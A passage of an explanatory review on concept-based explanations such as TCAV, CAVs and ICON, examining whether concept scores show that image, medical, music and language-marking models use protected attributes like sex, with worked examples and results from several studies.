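The auditors agree more closely, but collecting 10,000 random examples would not improve their agreement further. For the borderline inputs, S and τ would both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio would stay the same. Like the original score, the new one doesn't measure the size of an effect, because larger gradients would increase S and τ by the same factor.

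### Different pictures of the same thing

The usual repeated runs redraw the random pictures and keep the concept examples. When a CAV is the difference between two group averages, its variance is the sum of two parts, one for each group:

variance = (spread of random examples)/N + (spread of concept examples)/n

Here n is the number of concept examples. If the two spreads are equal and the auditor has 30 photographs of women, increasing the number of random pictures from 30 to 3,000 only halves the variance, because the other half comes from the 30 photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding concept examples made CAVs and sensitivities more stable, but the effect on TCAV scores was less predictable. They also warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

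In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the examples come from a different source. They used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

They first used a simple method that predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, they included "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, and "dog" and "water" with Pascal.

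Another method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons with the concepts they respond to. Of 123 neurons, about half got very different labels from the two collections (60 in the main text, 69 in the supplement). One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Some neurons respond to several concepts, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector for each of 32 concepts on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The classifiers worked well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 respectively. But the two vectors for a concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. (The paper's text gives 0.078, but the 32 values it lists average 0.087.) Even for "person", one of the most similar pairs, the angle was about 75 degrees.

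The study compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores. It used the network's second-to-last layer, where every picture in a class has the same sensitivity, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors 85 degrees apart would give opposite scores about 47% of the time. Real gradients aren't random, so the true figure could be lower. Some of the difference between the vectors may also be ordinary sampling error. Measuring the angle between two vectors from separate halves of ADE20k would help show how much.

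Much of the rest probably comes from what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. To check for this, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions on each collection. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation limited to named concepts is unlikely to do better, because the layer had access to all the activations.

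Their TCAV and NetDissect results come from a single network, and later researchers have more often built on them than repeated them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines properties of the vectors that could cause such problems, including disagreement between layers. *α-TCAV* adds evidence about the scores themselves from an experiment on bird photographs, which estimated the direction for each of ten attributes in two ways. One method compared all the birds that had the attribute with all those that didn't. The other made the comparison within each species and averaged the results, so that the direction would depend less on which species tended to have the attribute. The share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two methods. Smoothing the score did not solve this. For some of the smoothed scores, the error relative to the second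 method rose slightly with more data, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

An auditor of a hiring model faces the same choice. Comparing all the women with all the men may produce a vector that partly represents their jobs, and comparing them within each job would reduce this. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the training data. This makes the vector more relevant to the pictures the model learned from, but the probe set is likely to contain the same link between sex and occupation, so the "female" vector may still partly represent occupation.

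### Concepts harder to learn than the class

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets and uses this to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are used to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of an image network, and compared the results with how well the scene classifier recognised its classes. They measured both by average precision, which is high only if the pictures that contain the concept or class rank above nearly all the others, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class was.

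The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The "bathroom" scene scored 43.3%, higher than the concepts "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and "bathtub" (11.1%). For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, the five main concepts in the explanation included at least one that was harder to learn than the scene.

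These low figures are compatible with AUROCs of around 0.9. Suppose one picture in 365 contains a concept, and a classifier flags every such picture but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will wrongly flag about 18 pictures for each one it flags correctly, even though it ranks most pictures correctly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This is a sensible precaution, though a linear classifier could miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. Hard concepts are also likely to give less repeatable scores, because the concept vector depends more on which examples the auditor chose.

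### How many concepts can people use?

Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to tick the concepts they saw in each of a set of photographs. An interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four scenes, and the workers guessed which scene the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the predicted scene the highest score. Another 25 workers saw ten example pictures per scene instead of concepts.

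| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that workers ticked | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the workers' ticks gave the right scene the highest score. Results varied widely within each group, and most groups had only 25 people, so the small advantage over example pictures could be due to chance.

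After seeing that explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often, the workers chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. Most (82%) chose eight, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 rests mainly on these preferences rather than on how well the workers did the task. They already missed more concepts with 16 than with eight, the share of correct scenes barely changed between eight and 32, and no one had to tick more than 32. Most of the workers knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers might accept longer explanations.

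The study used weighted sums of concepts, not TCAV scores, but a long list of TCAV scores would probably be hard to use too. NetDissect uses 1,197 concepts. An auditor who tests that many has to choose a few dozen to report, and another auditor with the same scores might choose different ones.

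## Does a high concept score show that the model uses the concept?

A high score for "female" in a hiring model could have three explanations. The layer may carry information about sex that the network never uses. Sex may be correlated with something the network does use, such as clothing. Or the network may rely on sex itself. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a protected attribute has to tell these apart, but a concept score often does not distinguish them.

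### Information a network carries but doesn't use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the shapes in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes activations for each one. To find which activations affected the answer, they copied a patch's activations from one image into the network's run on another and checked whether the count changed.

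In the final layers, a linear classifier could predict the number of shapes from the patches containing them with over 90% accuracy, but copying these patches had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier was much less accurate, yet copying a patch from an image of two shapes into an image of one could change the answer from one to two. Classifier accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the network used the count in the final layers, and would have missed its influence in the middle ones. The experiment used one small network and artificial images, though the pattern held across the 20 image pairs tested.

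*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Gemma language model. The researchers took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and broke its direction down into simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones.

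TCAV has some protection against this problem because it uses the gradient. If later layers don't use an activation, its gradient is zero and the activation adds nothing to the sensitivity. But the gradient can't correct a vector that represents the wrong thing. A classifier may succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common each word is.

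### Concepts that share a direction

A made-up hiring model has one activation that responds to neckties and another that responds to male faces. Only the necktie activation raises the "hire" logit, so the logit's gradient is (1, 0) for every applicant. A CAV for "male" that captured only the face would be (0, 1), and the sensitivity would be 0. But if most of the men in the probe set wear ties, the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity would then be 0.6 for every applicant, giving "male" a TCAV score of 1.

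Nicolson, Schut and colleagues call this entanglement, one of three properties of CAVs they examine in *Explaining Explainability*. They define the CAV for one concept as entangled with a second concept if activations from images containing the second concept align better with the CAV than activations from images without that concept.

They demonstrated it with Elements, a set of computer-drawn images that each contain several objects of different colours, shapes and textures. The network had to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles". In one version of the data, all combinations were equally likely. In a second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In a third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" lined up more closely as the link grew stronger, and in the third version they pointed in nearly the same direction.

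When all combinations were equally likely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles" across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had high scores. Nicolson and colleagues consider the scores for "red" misleading, because the network correctly identified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle and so probably did not need colour.

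That doesn't quite follow. In this version of the data, every red striped object is a striped triangle, so the network could treat red as extra evidence without making a mistake. One could test this by showing it a red striped square and checking whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises. The coloured-bars experiment is better evidence that a TCAV score can mislead in this way, because recolouring the bars did not change the predictions.

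The CAV for "red" also pointed away from those for "green" and "blue", so it partly meant "not green" and "not blue". This effect was weaker with six colours than with three. Data sets often treat racial categories as mutually exclusive, like these colours, so a score for one group may partly reflect how the model responds to the others.

*Explaining Explainability* recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts and distrusting a high score when two of them are similar. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) try to separate the vectors instead. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits, they found groups of similar CAVs for traits common among men, such as beards and neckties, and for traits common among women. They trained all the CAVs together, with a penalty for any pair that was not at right angles. The vectors became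 almost perpendicular and on average still separated their concepts nearly as well as before, although the vector for "young" did noticeably worse.

They then used the vectors to edit photographs. The ordinary "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added the tie and changed the rest of the photograph much less. In another test, they trained a classifier to associate a timestamp with blond hair and subtracted the timestamp vector from its activations. The ordinary vector helped only slightly on stamped pictures and made the classifier much less accurate on unstamped ones, because it removed other concepts too. The adjusted vector worked well on both.

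A timestamp is clearly separate from blond hair, so it is easy to say what a clean timestamp vector should contain. This is much harder for sex, because if the "male" vector has to be at right angles to "beard", "necktie" and every other trait more common in men, it's unclear what it still represents. Moving any of the vectors, including ones that were already correct, can also satisfy the penalty.

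### Different layers, different answers

Another of the three properties is inconsistency across layers. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. Two CAVs for the same concept are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Moving along either vector would then have the same effect on the output. This is nearly always impossible, because networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If an activation is 2, adding 1 raises the result by 1. If it is −3, adding 1 leaves the result at zero. No single vector in the later layer can match both changes.

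Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's scores can also conflict between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the logit at one layer and lower it at the next, although shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at both. To see how often this happens, they computed |2(p − 0.5)|, where *p* is the share of layers in which a concept scored above the average for random CAVs. With eight layers, this is 1 if all the scores fall on the same side of that average, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

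The average score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the class and concept combinations, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. Results from different layers therefore usually agree, but an auditor who tests only one layer has a fair chance of getting a result that conflicts with those from other layers. The recommendation is to test several layers, which also makes it harder for a company to report only the one that suits it.

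The third property is dependence on position, which means that a CAV aligns better with images that have the concept in one place than with images that have it elsewhere. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV made from stripes on the left had a high score, while one made from stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. Activations in a convolutional network are arranged in a spatial grid, so an analyst can check for this dependence by plotting the length of the part of the CAV that corresponds to each grid position. An auditor whose photographs of women are all centred portraits should probably make this plot.

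### A skin-cancer model with plausible scores

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network they had trained to recognise melanoma. The concepts included signs that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks, and possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture. Each medical sign was labelled regular, irregular or absent.

The classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate at distinguishing a medical sign from random skin images. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images labelled "absent". With both kinds of negative example, many of the concept scores agreed across layers and looked medically sensible. Irregular signs, for example, had high scores for cancer.

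However, the choice of negative examples had changed what the vectors meant. With "absent" images as the contrast, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two are opposites. Both vectors probably separated lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them. With random images as the contrast, this pattern disappeared, but those classifiers were barely better than guessing. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical scores was meaningful.

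So it is not enough for a score to be consistent across layers and look sensible to show that the score is valid. The classifiers for the distractions were 80% to 90% accurate, but the result for the ruler was still above the random average in one layer and below it in another.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, blame many of these failures on testing concepts one at a time. Their method, ICON, asks how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains when all the other concepts and the true outcome are taken into account. It works as follows:

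1. Collect inputs from outside the training data, with labels for every concept and for the outcome. Put all the labels and activations on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts (including the outcome) that vary together most strongly. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and find the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1%.
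4. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight goes first and gets everything it can explain. Each later concept gets only what it adds.
5. Total each concept's shares. Whatever is left over is the unexplained share.

The shares for the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained part always add up to 1. A large unexplained share is a warning that the list of concepts may be incomplete, a warning that neither a probe nor a TCAV score can provide.

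Rane and colleagues tested ICON against known answers. They generated images from a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the images, and trained 90 networks on the images. The error in the table is the fraction of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
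| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Most of the other methods' errors in the two hidden layers came from concepts that were only correlated with an influential concept and from two concepts that influenced both the image and the outcome. The simulation favours ICON somewhat, because it defines a concept's true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with probes and CAVs imperfect. But the best competing methods also measured explained variance, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.39 is a fair result.

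In a second test, they trained a network on skin images that never showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then audited it with images in which they had added this artifact to some melanomas, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, rising with the correlation, and the CAV scores were high and erratic.

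This is good evidence against probes, but the test was hard for CAVs. A single CAV can only score 0 or 1 at the logits, and Rane and colleagues measured importance as the distance from 0.5, so either score counts as maximum importance. Nicolson and colleagues avoid layers with this problem. The correct importance also may not have been exactly zero, because a network may respond to an artifact that was absent from its training data. Adding the artifact to clean images and rerunning the network would show whether it responds.

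The most relevant case for fairness is a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the final output to sex than to any other concept, and after accounting for sex, actual binge drinking explained essentially nothing more. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to drinking and several health measures too, so its results left it unclear whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

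Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on a sample in which men and women were equally likely to be binge drinkers. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so its advantage over guessing was about a third of the original network's. This supports ICON's result, though it comes from a different network. The original network received only scans, so it must have used some anatomical difference between men and women. ICON attributed this difference to sex because nothing else on the list matched it better.

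They also audited a network that estimates age from brain scans. The probe ranked age first, employment status second and sex third, while ICON scored employment status and sex near zero. After accounting for age and the other leading concepts, a statistical test found no significant link between the network's estimates and either employment status or sex. The three concepts that did have significant links were the ones ICON ranked highest after age.

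### Where ICON can go wrong

Giving shared variance to the concept with the larger weight is a convention, as Rane and colleagues say. Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one component, income alone explains 30%, and together they explain 45%. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 40% and income gets 5%. If income has the larger weight, it gets 30% and sex gets 15%. When the weights are close, a slightly different sample could change which one is larger. An auditor could report both figures for sex, 15% and 40%.

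The analysis can also attribute shared variance to the outcome, which is a problem when the outcome is itself biased. If managers who preferred men created the hiring records, a model trained on those records may learn to prefer men. Sex and the recorded outcome then explain some of the same variance. If the recorded outcome has the larger weight, the analysis attributes all of that shared variance to it, and sex may appear unimportant.

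ICON also assumes that concepts have linear effects. If sex had opposite effects on nursing and engineering applicants, those effects could cancel out, as they can in a TCAV score, and ICON would count them as unexplained. The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because its definition of true importance also leaves out effects that depend on two concepts together. In the skin-image networks, the unexplained share was around 80% or more in every hidden layer, and it could include both such effects and the effects of concepts that nobody had listed.

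Getting the labels is a practical obstacle to using ICON. It needed only about 250 examples in the simulation, but each must be labeled for every concept, and many companies don't record applicants' race or disability.

A more basic problem is that the share of variance a concept explains doesn't measure how much a model uses that concept. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features of an input, one simple and one complicated. The networks learned both perfectly, yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the complicated one about 5%. When the researchers changed the activations directly, reversing the answer for the complicated feature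 took a much smaller change than for the simple one.

They also found that features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, even though the networks again learned both perfectly. This matters for minorities. Suppose belonging to a group lowers an applicant's logit by 2, which would reduce a 50% chance of approval to 12%, and all other influences contribute a variance of 4 to the logit. If a share *p* of applicants belong to the group, membership adds 4p(1 − p) to the variance.

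| Group's share of applicants | Penalty for each member | Variance explained by membership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 10% | 2 | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 1% |

An auditor who dismissed anything around 1% would overlook a severe penalty against the smallest group.

Because ICON doesn't use the gradient, it also can't show whether later layers use what it finds in a hidden layer. It would probably give the count a large share in Huang and Chang's final-layer patches, although those patches had no effect on the answer. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept from layer to layer up to the output. At the output, however, ICON was no more accurate than the best of the older regression methods, which an auditor could apply to the model's scores without access to its activations.

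A concept's share of variance does not measure how many decisions depend on it. In the skin-image network with the strongest shortcut, the artifact had 43% of the importance assigned to the listed concepts and outcomes, but it raised the network's accuracy by only 7.0 percentage points. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and advise checking its results with targeted tests.

### Attributes that come with other traits

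Rane and colleagues designed ICON to find shortcuts, so they treat a high score for a concept that is merely correlated with what the model uses as a false positive. In a fairness audit, such a score may be a useful lead. If the made-up hiring model favours applicants who wear neckties, the score of 1 for "male" wrongly suggests that the model uses that concept, but the model still favours men as long as more men than women wear ties. This could be indirect discrimination.

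The imaginary lender that subtracts 10 points for part-time work shows how much ICON's attributions depend on the list of concepts. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and, for simplicity, the list omits the outcome. If the list includes working hours, ICON attributes all the variance in the lender's scores to hours and none to sex. If the list omits hours, ICON attributes 19% to sex and leaves 81% unexplained.

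Neither result shows that the lender approves 90% of the men and 50% of the women, so the auditor still has to compare approval rates. But running ICON both ways would show that it assigns the 19% to sex in one run and to working hours in the other, which would identify the rule that puts women at a disadvantage.

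## Do concept scores track measured unfairness?

An auditor who has a concept score still has to compare outcomes across groups. If concept scores rose and fell with the gap in outcomes, auditors could use them to choose which models to check first. The scores might also replace the comparison when nobody has recorded people's sex or race. Testing whether the scores track the gap requires measuring both in several models whose gaps differ in size.

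### Doctors, nurses and five sex ratios

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, ran such a test by training five classifiers to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from Google's image search. All five started from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and differed only in the sex ratio of their training pictures. For the first classifier, every doctor was a man and every nurse a woman. For the second, three-quarters of the doctors were men and three-quarters of the nurses were women. The third had a balanced set, and the last two had sets that favoured female doctors and male nurses in the same proportions as the first two had favoured the opposite.

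Unfairness here is the absolute difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over doctors and nurses. The first classifier recognised 81.0% of the male doctors but 62.8% of the female ones, and 77.5% of the female nurses but 57.0% of the male ones. The gaps are 18.2 and 20.5 points, so its unfairness is about 19.4 points.

They defined the concepts with 100 pictures of men and 100 of women in various occupations and sports. They computed a TCAV score for each sex and class, then averaged the differences between the sexes over the two classes. Because they had retrained only the later layers of AlexNet, all five classifiers shared the same concept vectors. Any difference in scores between classifiers therefore comes from how the retrained layers used the same activations, which makes the comparison better controlled than most.

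| Doctors who were men, and nurses who were women, in training | Unfairness (points) | "Men" score for doctor | "Women" score for doctor | "Men" score for nurse | "Women" score for nurse | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 54% | 98% | 56% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 96% | 57% | 93% | 57% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89% | 82% | 90% | 84% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 58% | 91% | 60% | 92% | 32.5 |
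| 0% | 25.9 | 62% | 94% | 61% | 98% | 34.5 |

The scores clearly separate the balanced classifier from the other four, but they are a poor guide to how unfair those four are. A gap of 3.7 points came with a larger score difference than a gap of 25.9. Across the four unbalanced classifiers, the rank correlation between unfairness and score difference is zero, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

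The 2.0 for the balanced classifier also looks like an error, because the calculation that reproduces the other four unfairness figures from the published accuracies gives 4.0. If 4.0 is correct, the classifier in the second row was very slightly fairer than the balanced one, although its score difference was nearly six times as large.

The TCAV score may still have been accurate for what it measures. The second classifier could have responded to sex in nearly every picture while clothes and stethoscopes usually determined its prediction. Tong and Kagal similarly explain that a positive slope for a picture does not necessarily mean the concept determined the prediction.

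### When both classes get a high score

In the first row, "men" scored 100% for doctor and 98% for nurse. The classifier recognised far fewer male nurses than female nurses, but someone who saw only the nurse scores would conclude that it favoured male nurses. For all four unbalanced classifiers, the nurse scores suggest the opposite of the measured bias.

A two-class decision depends on the difference between the two logits, which a score for either logit alone doesn't measure. A small step in the "men" direction could raise both logits in nearly every picture but raise the doctor logit more. The problem isn't visible in the table's average score difference, because that average doesn't show which sex had the higher score.

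The paper describes each sex as the contrast for the other, which should make the two vectors opposites and their scores add up to 100%. The scores actually add up to between 149% and 174%, so the vectors can't have been exact opposites. Both may partly represent something the two sets of pictures had in common, such as a person standing in the middle.

### Saliency maps and white faces

Tong and Kagal also tried Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map that highlights the image regions contributing most to a prediction. For each classifier, they counted how many of 200 maps highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one sex. The share was between 16% and 20% for every classifier, including the balanced one, so the measure was nearly useless for telling them apart.

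A more complicated measure did better. It took the maps that highlighted such features and compared how often the prediction was wrong for each sex. The difference was 10.8 points for the balanced classifier, and 59.6 and 39.3 for the two most unbalanced ones. But this calculation requires each person's sex and correct occupation, and an auditor who has those can measure the accuracy gap directly.

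Most of the people in the concept pictures were white, which introduced another bias. In a second experiment, with basketball and volleyball players, this raised the scores for sex for volleyball but not for basketball, so those scores partly measured race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises a related concern about medicine, where concept vectors made from images of the majority population may be less meaningful for minority patients.

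The doctor and nurse data contained only 1,600 pictures, 400 for each combination of sex and occupation. Even if every picture had served as a test case, the standard error of the unfairness figure would be about two points, so the gaps of 3.7 and 2.0 (or 4.0) are indistinguishable. Sampling error of that size can't explain the difference between 3.7 and 25.9, though retraining each classifier might have changed the figures somewhat. The researchers concluded that explanations estimated the degree of bias worse than an ordinary audit did and took about as much work.

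### How a harmless model can outscore a harmful one

Two invented hiring models illustrate why a concept score can fail to match the harm a model causes. An auditor tests both models for the concept "male" on the same 100 qualified applicants, using the slope of the "hire" logit minus the "reject" logit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to "male" | 0.01 for all 100 | 3 for 40 applicants, −0.01 for the other 60 |
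| TCAV score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Decisions that change after one full step along "male" | 0 | 40 |

Suppose the slopes stay the same over a full step of length 1 toward "male". In model A, an applicant whose logits differ by 0.5 goes from a 62.2% probability of "hire" to 62.5%. In model B, an applicant whose logits differ by −1 goes from 27% to 88%. If all 40 strongly affected applicants start at −1 and the threshold is 50%, this step would change model B's prediction to "hire" for every one of them.

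Yet model A gets the highest possible score. Model B's score is below 0.5, which normally means the concept tends to count against an applicant. Averaging the sensitivities, as Kim and colleagues' remark about using their size would allow, puts the models in the right order, with 0.01 for A and about 1.19 for B. But averaging would fail if 20 of the 40 applicants had a sensitivity of 3 and the other 20 had −3, because the average would be 0. Smoothing the count, as in *α-TCAV*, doesn't help because the smoothed score still doesn't measure the size of an effect.

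In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier similar to model A. They shuffled the melanoma labels on its training images, so it had no real pattern to learn. Its logits barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers. But its largest TCAV concept effect was 83% of the typical value for the real classifiers.

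The researchers also used a diffusion model to generate images in which one medical sign became stronger, and recorded how much the logit changed. The shuffled classifier's largest effect was only 2% of the typical value because its outputs were so small. Dividing each classifier's effects by the usual variation in its logits raised the figure to 47%. An auditor who cares about consequences would want the measure to reflect the small outputs.

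They then built 16 classifiers with known targets. For each target sign, such as irregular pigmentation, they paired images that differed in that sign but were similar in the other six on a medical checklist, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Editing the images identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers, and TCAV did so for 11. TCAV's results also varied more with the random starting point of training. Among classifiers that differed only in that starting point, the average correlation between concept rankings was 0.32 for TCAV and 0.88 for image editing.

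Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV partly at layers followed only by averaging and a linear step. Aslam and colleagues' proof applies there, so each run can only give a score of 0 or 1. With Captum, a widely used software library, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. TCAV might have done better at earlier layers. The image edits that strengthened the pigmentation also added a bluish-white veil, so they did not change the pigmentation alone. The concepts were medical signs, so the experiment is evidence about whether TCAV finds what a classifier learned, not about whether it tracks gaps between groups of patients.

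### A fairness measure for tables

Pendyala and Choi (2022) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*. They proposed using TCAV as a fairness measure for models that work with tables. A concept is a condition on a column, such as "sex is female" or "age is under 25", and the rows that do and don't meet it form the probe set.

Their "TCAV score" is the average sensitivity, while the original is the share of sensitivities that are positive, so theirs keeps the size of the effect. They call a model fair if its scores for "female" and "male" are equal for every class. When a column has only two values, the two vectors are roughly opposites, so a score of −0.6 for "female" implies about 0.6 for "male". The scores can therefore be equal only if both are close to zero.

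To test the idea, they made versions of a census dataset with different gaps between the shares of men and women who had high incomes, and trained a network on each version. As the networks came closer to satisfying demographic parity, the difference between the concept scores for men and women also shrank towards zero.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, so that the logit is w · a + b. The gap between the average logits of women and men is then

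w · (average activations of women − average activations of men)

If the CAV is the difference between those two average activations, scaled to a length of 1, the sensitivity equals the gap in average logits divided by the distance between the average activations. If women's average logit is 1.2 lower and the average activations are 2 apart, the sensitivity to "female" is −0.6. This holds whatever causes the gap. If a network applied the imaginary lender's rule, which penalises part-time work and ignores sex, a "female" vector made from the lender's own applicants would partly represent part-time work, and the score for approval would be negative.

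Entanglement can make a concept score a better guide to disparities, even though it makes the score misleading about causes. This requires that the concept examples come from the people the model judges, that the network be nearly linear from the layer where the concept is measured onward, and that the score keep the size of the sensitivities. Tong and Kagal's test did not meet the first or last condition. Pendyala and Choi found the concept vector by training a classifier instead of subtracting averages, so the relationship between score and disparity is only approximate for their model.

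The benefit to an auditor is less clear, because making the vector requires a record of each person's sex, and with that record the auditor can compare approval rates directly. Pendyala and Choi see the benefit as finding which layers contribute to the bias, but they didn't check this by changing a layer. Opposite effects on different people can also cancel out in the average. Their evidence covers one data set, one protected attribute and one fairness measure. The work began as a course project, and it shows the match between concept scores and unfairness in a graph without giving a correlation.

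### Singers who sound like their genre

Bias researchers also use the name TCAV for scores that involve no prediction. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) studied four networks that turn music into vectors, which other programs can use to tag or recommend songs, for instance. They trained classifiers to separate female singers from male ones in these vectors. Their score for a genre is the share of its tracks that fall on the female side. They took any consistent departure from 50% as a sign of bias, because half the test tracks in each genre had female singers and half had male singers.

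Metal and hip-hop tended to fall below 50%. Results for other genres varied by network. Classical music was well on the male side in MERT but on the female side in the other three networks. The largest departures from 50% were in MuQ-MuLan, which was trained on music paired with text, although the classifiers separated the sexes least accurately in that network.

Suppose the classifier labels 70% of the women who sing metal, and 10% of the men, as women. The score is then 40%. This shows that the classifier is more likely to label metal singers of either sex as male than it is singers in general. That could matter if someone used the vectors to sort songs by genre, because a woman's metal song might then be harder to recognise as metal. But no one trained a genre classifier, so there were no decisions or outcomes to check for unfairness.

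The conference published its reviews of the paper, and two of the three reviewers initially leaned towards rejecting it. One pointed out that a genre classifier would have been easy to add and would have allowed real TCAV, and suggested renaming the score. Another asked whether the test tracks were balanced. If 80% of the metal tracks had male singers, even a perfect classifier would give metal a score of 20%. A third doubted that songs led by men and songs led by women are otherwise alike, since the backing may differ too. The final decision gave Gebhardt and colleagues "the benefit of the doubt" about the balance of the test tracks, and the published version describes the test sets as balanced.

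The reviewers also questioned the proposed remedy, which adds some of the "female" vector to the hip-hop vector. The change steadily lowered the share of men among the tracks ranked highest for hip-hop, but one reviewer noted that it alters the ranking without changing the network.

### Marking spoken English

Automatic marking of language tests is a more useful comparison because the marks affect people's jobs and visas. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two networks that mark spoken English from 0 to 6. One takes only a transcript as input, and the other also takes the recording. They measured sensitivity to a concept by the angle between the concept's vector and the gradient of the mark.

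The table gives the cosine of that angle for the network that reads transcripts. The cosine is positive if moving towards the concept raises the mark, and zero if the concept makes no difference. The last column gives the accuracy of the classifier used to derive the vector at the second layer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Group | Gap in human examiners' marks | Cosine, first layer | Cosine, second layer | Classifier accuracy |
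|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 65.6% |
| Gujarati speakers | −0.45 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 66.4% |
| Aged 30 or under | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 54.3% |
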